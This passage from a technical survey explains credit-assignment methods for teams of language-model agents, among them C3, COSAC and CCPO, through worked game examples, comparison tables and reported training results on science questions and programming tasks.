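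C3 also used fewer training tokens (120 million) than MAPPO (192 million) or MAGRPO (214 million). Two plans with four solutions each take ten messages, while eight separate plan-and-solution runs take sixteen.

### Fitting a sum to the team's scores

C3 has to score every replay, which is expensive if scoring means running a robot or paying for a human judgement. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this by fitting a model to the scores they already have and using it to score the replays. Their basic model is a sum of one term per agent, like VDN's:

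$$\hat f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^n \hat\varphi_i(a_i).$$

Unlike VDN, COSAC uses its sum only to compute credit, not to choose actions. It fits the sum by least-squares regression with a small penalty on large coefficients.

The regression needs a limited set of actions, so COSAC first sorts messages into types. For multiple-choice questions, the type is the chosen letter. For code, a separate network turns each message into a list of numbers, and COSAC groups similar messages into four to eight types per agent.

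To compute agent $i$'s credit, COSAC compares the expected score just after its message with the expected score just before. Write $a_{<i}$ for the messages before agent $i$'s and $a_{\le i}$ for those up to and including it. The two expectations are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid a_{\le i}] = \sum_{j<i}\hat\varphi_j(a_j) + \hat\varphi_i(a_i) + \sum_{j>i}\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{\le i}],$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f \mid a_{<i}] = \sum_{j<i}\hat\varphi_j(a_j) + \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_i \mid a_{<i}] + \sum_{j>i}\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{<i}].$$

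The first sum is the same in both lines because the earlier agents have already written their messages. It cancels when we subtract:

$$\hat A_i = \underbrace{\hat\varphi_i(a_i) - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_i \mid a_{<i}]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{\le i}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_{<i}]\bigr)}_{\text{effect through later agents}}.$$

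Adding a constant to all of agent $i$'s terms also leaves its credit unchanged, because $\hat\varphi_i(a_i)$ and its average change by the same amount. The individual terms are as arbitrary as VDN's utilities, but COSAC's credit depends only on the differences between them.

COSAC estimates the effect through later agents by having the models write several continuations and scoring these with $\hat f$. It updates the agents in the order they act. When it reaches agent $i$, that agent and all later ones still have the policies that produced the data, so the old runs need no reweighting.

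If agent 1 flips a coin to choose its action in the running game and agent 2 copies that action nine times in ten, the team earns 3.7 on average. Without the small penalty, the best sum gives each agent's B a lead of 4 over A. Agent 1's choice of B has a direct effect of 2, half that lead, because agent 1 would have played B half the time anyway. Choosing B also raises the chance that agent 2 plays B from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. The table compares the resulting credits with the true ones, which C3 would approach with enough replays.

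| Credit | Agent 1 at (B,B) | Agent 2 at (B,B) | Agent 1 at (B,A) | Agent 2 at (B,A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score minus its average | 4.3 | 4.3 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| True credit | 3.6 | 0.7 | 3.6 | −6.3 |
| COSAC with a sum | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −3.6 |

COSAC gets agent 1's credit right because the fitted sum matches the average payoff after each of agent 1's actions. For agent 2, the sum puts B 4 above A whatever agent 1 did, although the true difference is 7 if agent 1 played B and 1 if it played A. If the payoff for (A,A) were 2 instead of 0, COSAC would favour B for agent 2 after agent 1 played A, lowering the payoff from 2 to 1.

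Adding a term for each pair of actions can fix this. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game with two agents and four actions each, where the average reward is 1 if the two action numbers are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. The pair terms cut the mean squared error in agent 2's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. COSAC with the plain sum learned more slowly than MAGRPO, but adding the pair terms made it learn faster than MAGRPO. The number of pair terms grows quickly with team size.

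### How well COSAC trains language models

In the question about materials, COSAC gave the four models credits of +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so both correct answers got positive credit. But COSAC scored only the chosen letter. The first model correctly chose air, and its message got positive credit even though it gave the false explanation that "only a solid expands to fill space".

The example comes from a test with ten science questions, in which a team of four small models trained on one question at a time. When the score rewarded agreement on the correct answer, it averaged 0.72 over training with COSAC and 0.66 with MAGRPO. When the score was the share of correct answers, MAGRPO finished slightly higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for COSAC. The test measured learning on the training questions, so it doesn't show whether the teams improved on new ones.

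C3 did worse than both, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Deshmukh and colleagues gave C3 only two starting runs per update, compared with eight for the other methods, to keep the number of scored runs similar.

They also trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser on ten programming tasks. The average score during training was 0.95 with COSAC and 0.87 with MAGRPO. Most of that gain came from one task, converting degrees to radians, where COSAC averaged 0.96 and MAGRPO averaged 0.31. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods ended with the same score. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high as MAGRPO's, to make up for its smaller credits.

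COSAC requires extra text but no extra scores. In the programming test, each update used twelve runs containing 48 messages in total. Generating four continuations after each message added another 288, because every later agent had to write again in each one. This is worthwhile if scoring takes a lot of time or compute, but it saves little on mathematics problems, where checking an answer takes almost none.

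### Redundant and indispensable agents

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes both CCPO and C3 as leave-one-out methods, but CCPO leaves out an agent, while C3 leaves a message out of the average that message is compared with.

| | CCPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The question and the Solver's policy | The text so far and all policies | The text so far and the policies of this and later agents |
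| Default | No message from the Thinker | Other messages the agent might have written | The average over the agent's possible messages |
| Extra generations | One Solver answer per run | The rest of the run for each alternative | The rest of the run, several times after each message |
| Extra scores | One per run | One per replay | None |

The choice of default matters most when agents can replace each other or can't succeed alone. Consider two versions of the running game. In one, the team gets a reward of 8 if at least one agent plays B, and in the other, only if both do. Otherwise the reward is 0. Each agent chooses its action by an independent coin flip. The table shows the credits of agents 1 and 2 at (B,B), treating an absent agent as if it played A.

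| Method | One B is enough | Both Bs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared score minus its average | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| Removing one agent | 0 and 0 | 8 and 8 |
| C3 with many replays | 2 and 0 | 2 and 4 |
| COSAC with a sum | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

If one B is enough, removing either agent alone doesn't change the payoff, so both get zero credit even though the team would earn nothing if both were removed. C3 gives all the credit to agent 1, because agent 1's B had already secured the 8 when agent 2 acted. If both Bs are needed, C3 gives agent 2 more credit than agent 1, because agent 2 completes the pair. C3's credits add up to the payoff minus its average, but they depend on who acts first, even when the agents are otherwise identical. COSAC's sum is the same in both games.

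If both agents learn to play B every time, C3 and COSAC give them zero credit in both games, as COMA would. In the game that needs both Bs, removal still gives each agent a credit of 8. Removal is therefore suited to deciding whether to keep an agent. For training, it makes more sense to compare messages, because training can only change what the agent writes.

None of the methods solves the problem of tightly coupled tasks. For example, if a new kind of plan helps only when the second agent also changes how it reads plans, replays with that agent frozen will show no benefit.

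### When a shared score is enough

Some recent work does not assign separate credit to each agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage, as MAPPO does, and lets the agents learn their roles and hierarchy.

Deshmukh and colleagues' simulations suggest that COSAC does better relative to MAGRPO as the team grows. They gave each method the same number of scored runs and measured how far the team fell short of the best possible reward during training. With two agents, the normalised shortfall was 0.116 for MAGRPO and 0.125 for COSAC. With four, the methods were about equal, and with ten, the shortfall was 0.125 for MAGRPO and 0.102 for COSAC. This fits the theory, since noise from teammates grows with the size of the team.

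Credit can also guide changes to a team whose models stay fixed. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) presents a method that rewrites the instructions, or skills, that each agent follows. The method runs every question several times with the same skills, compares the runs agent by agent, and assigns credit to each agent's use of a skill. When the researchers planted harmful skills, the method identified all of them and restored the team's performance. A rival method judged each run by itself and gave a harmful skill credit for successes in which it was merely present.
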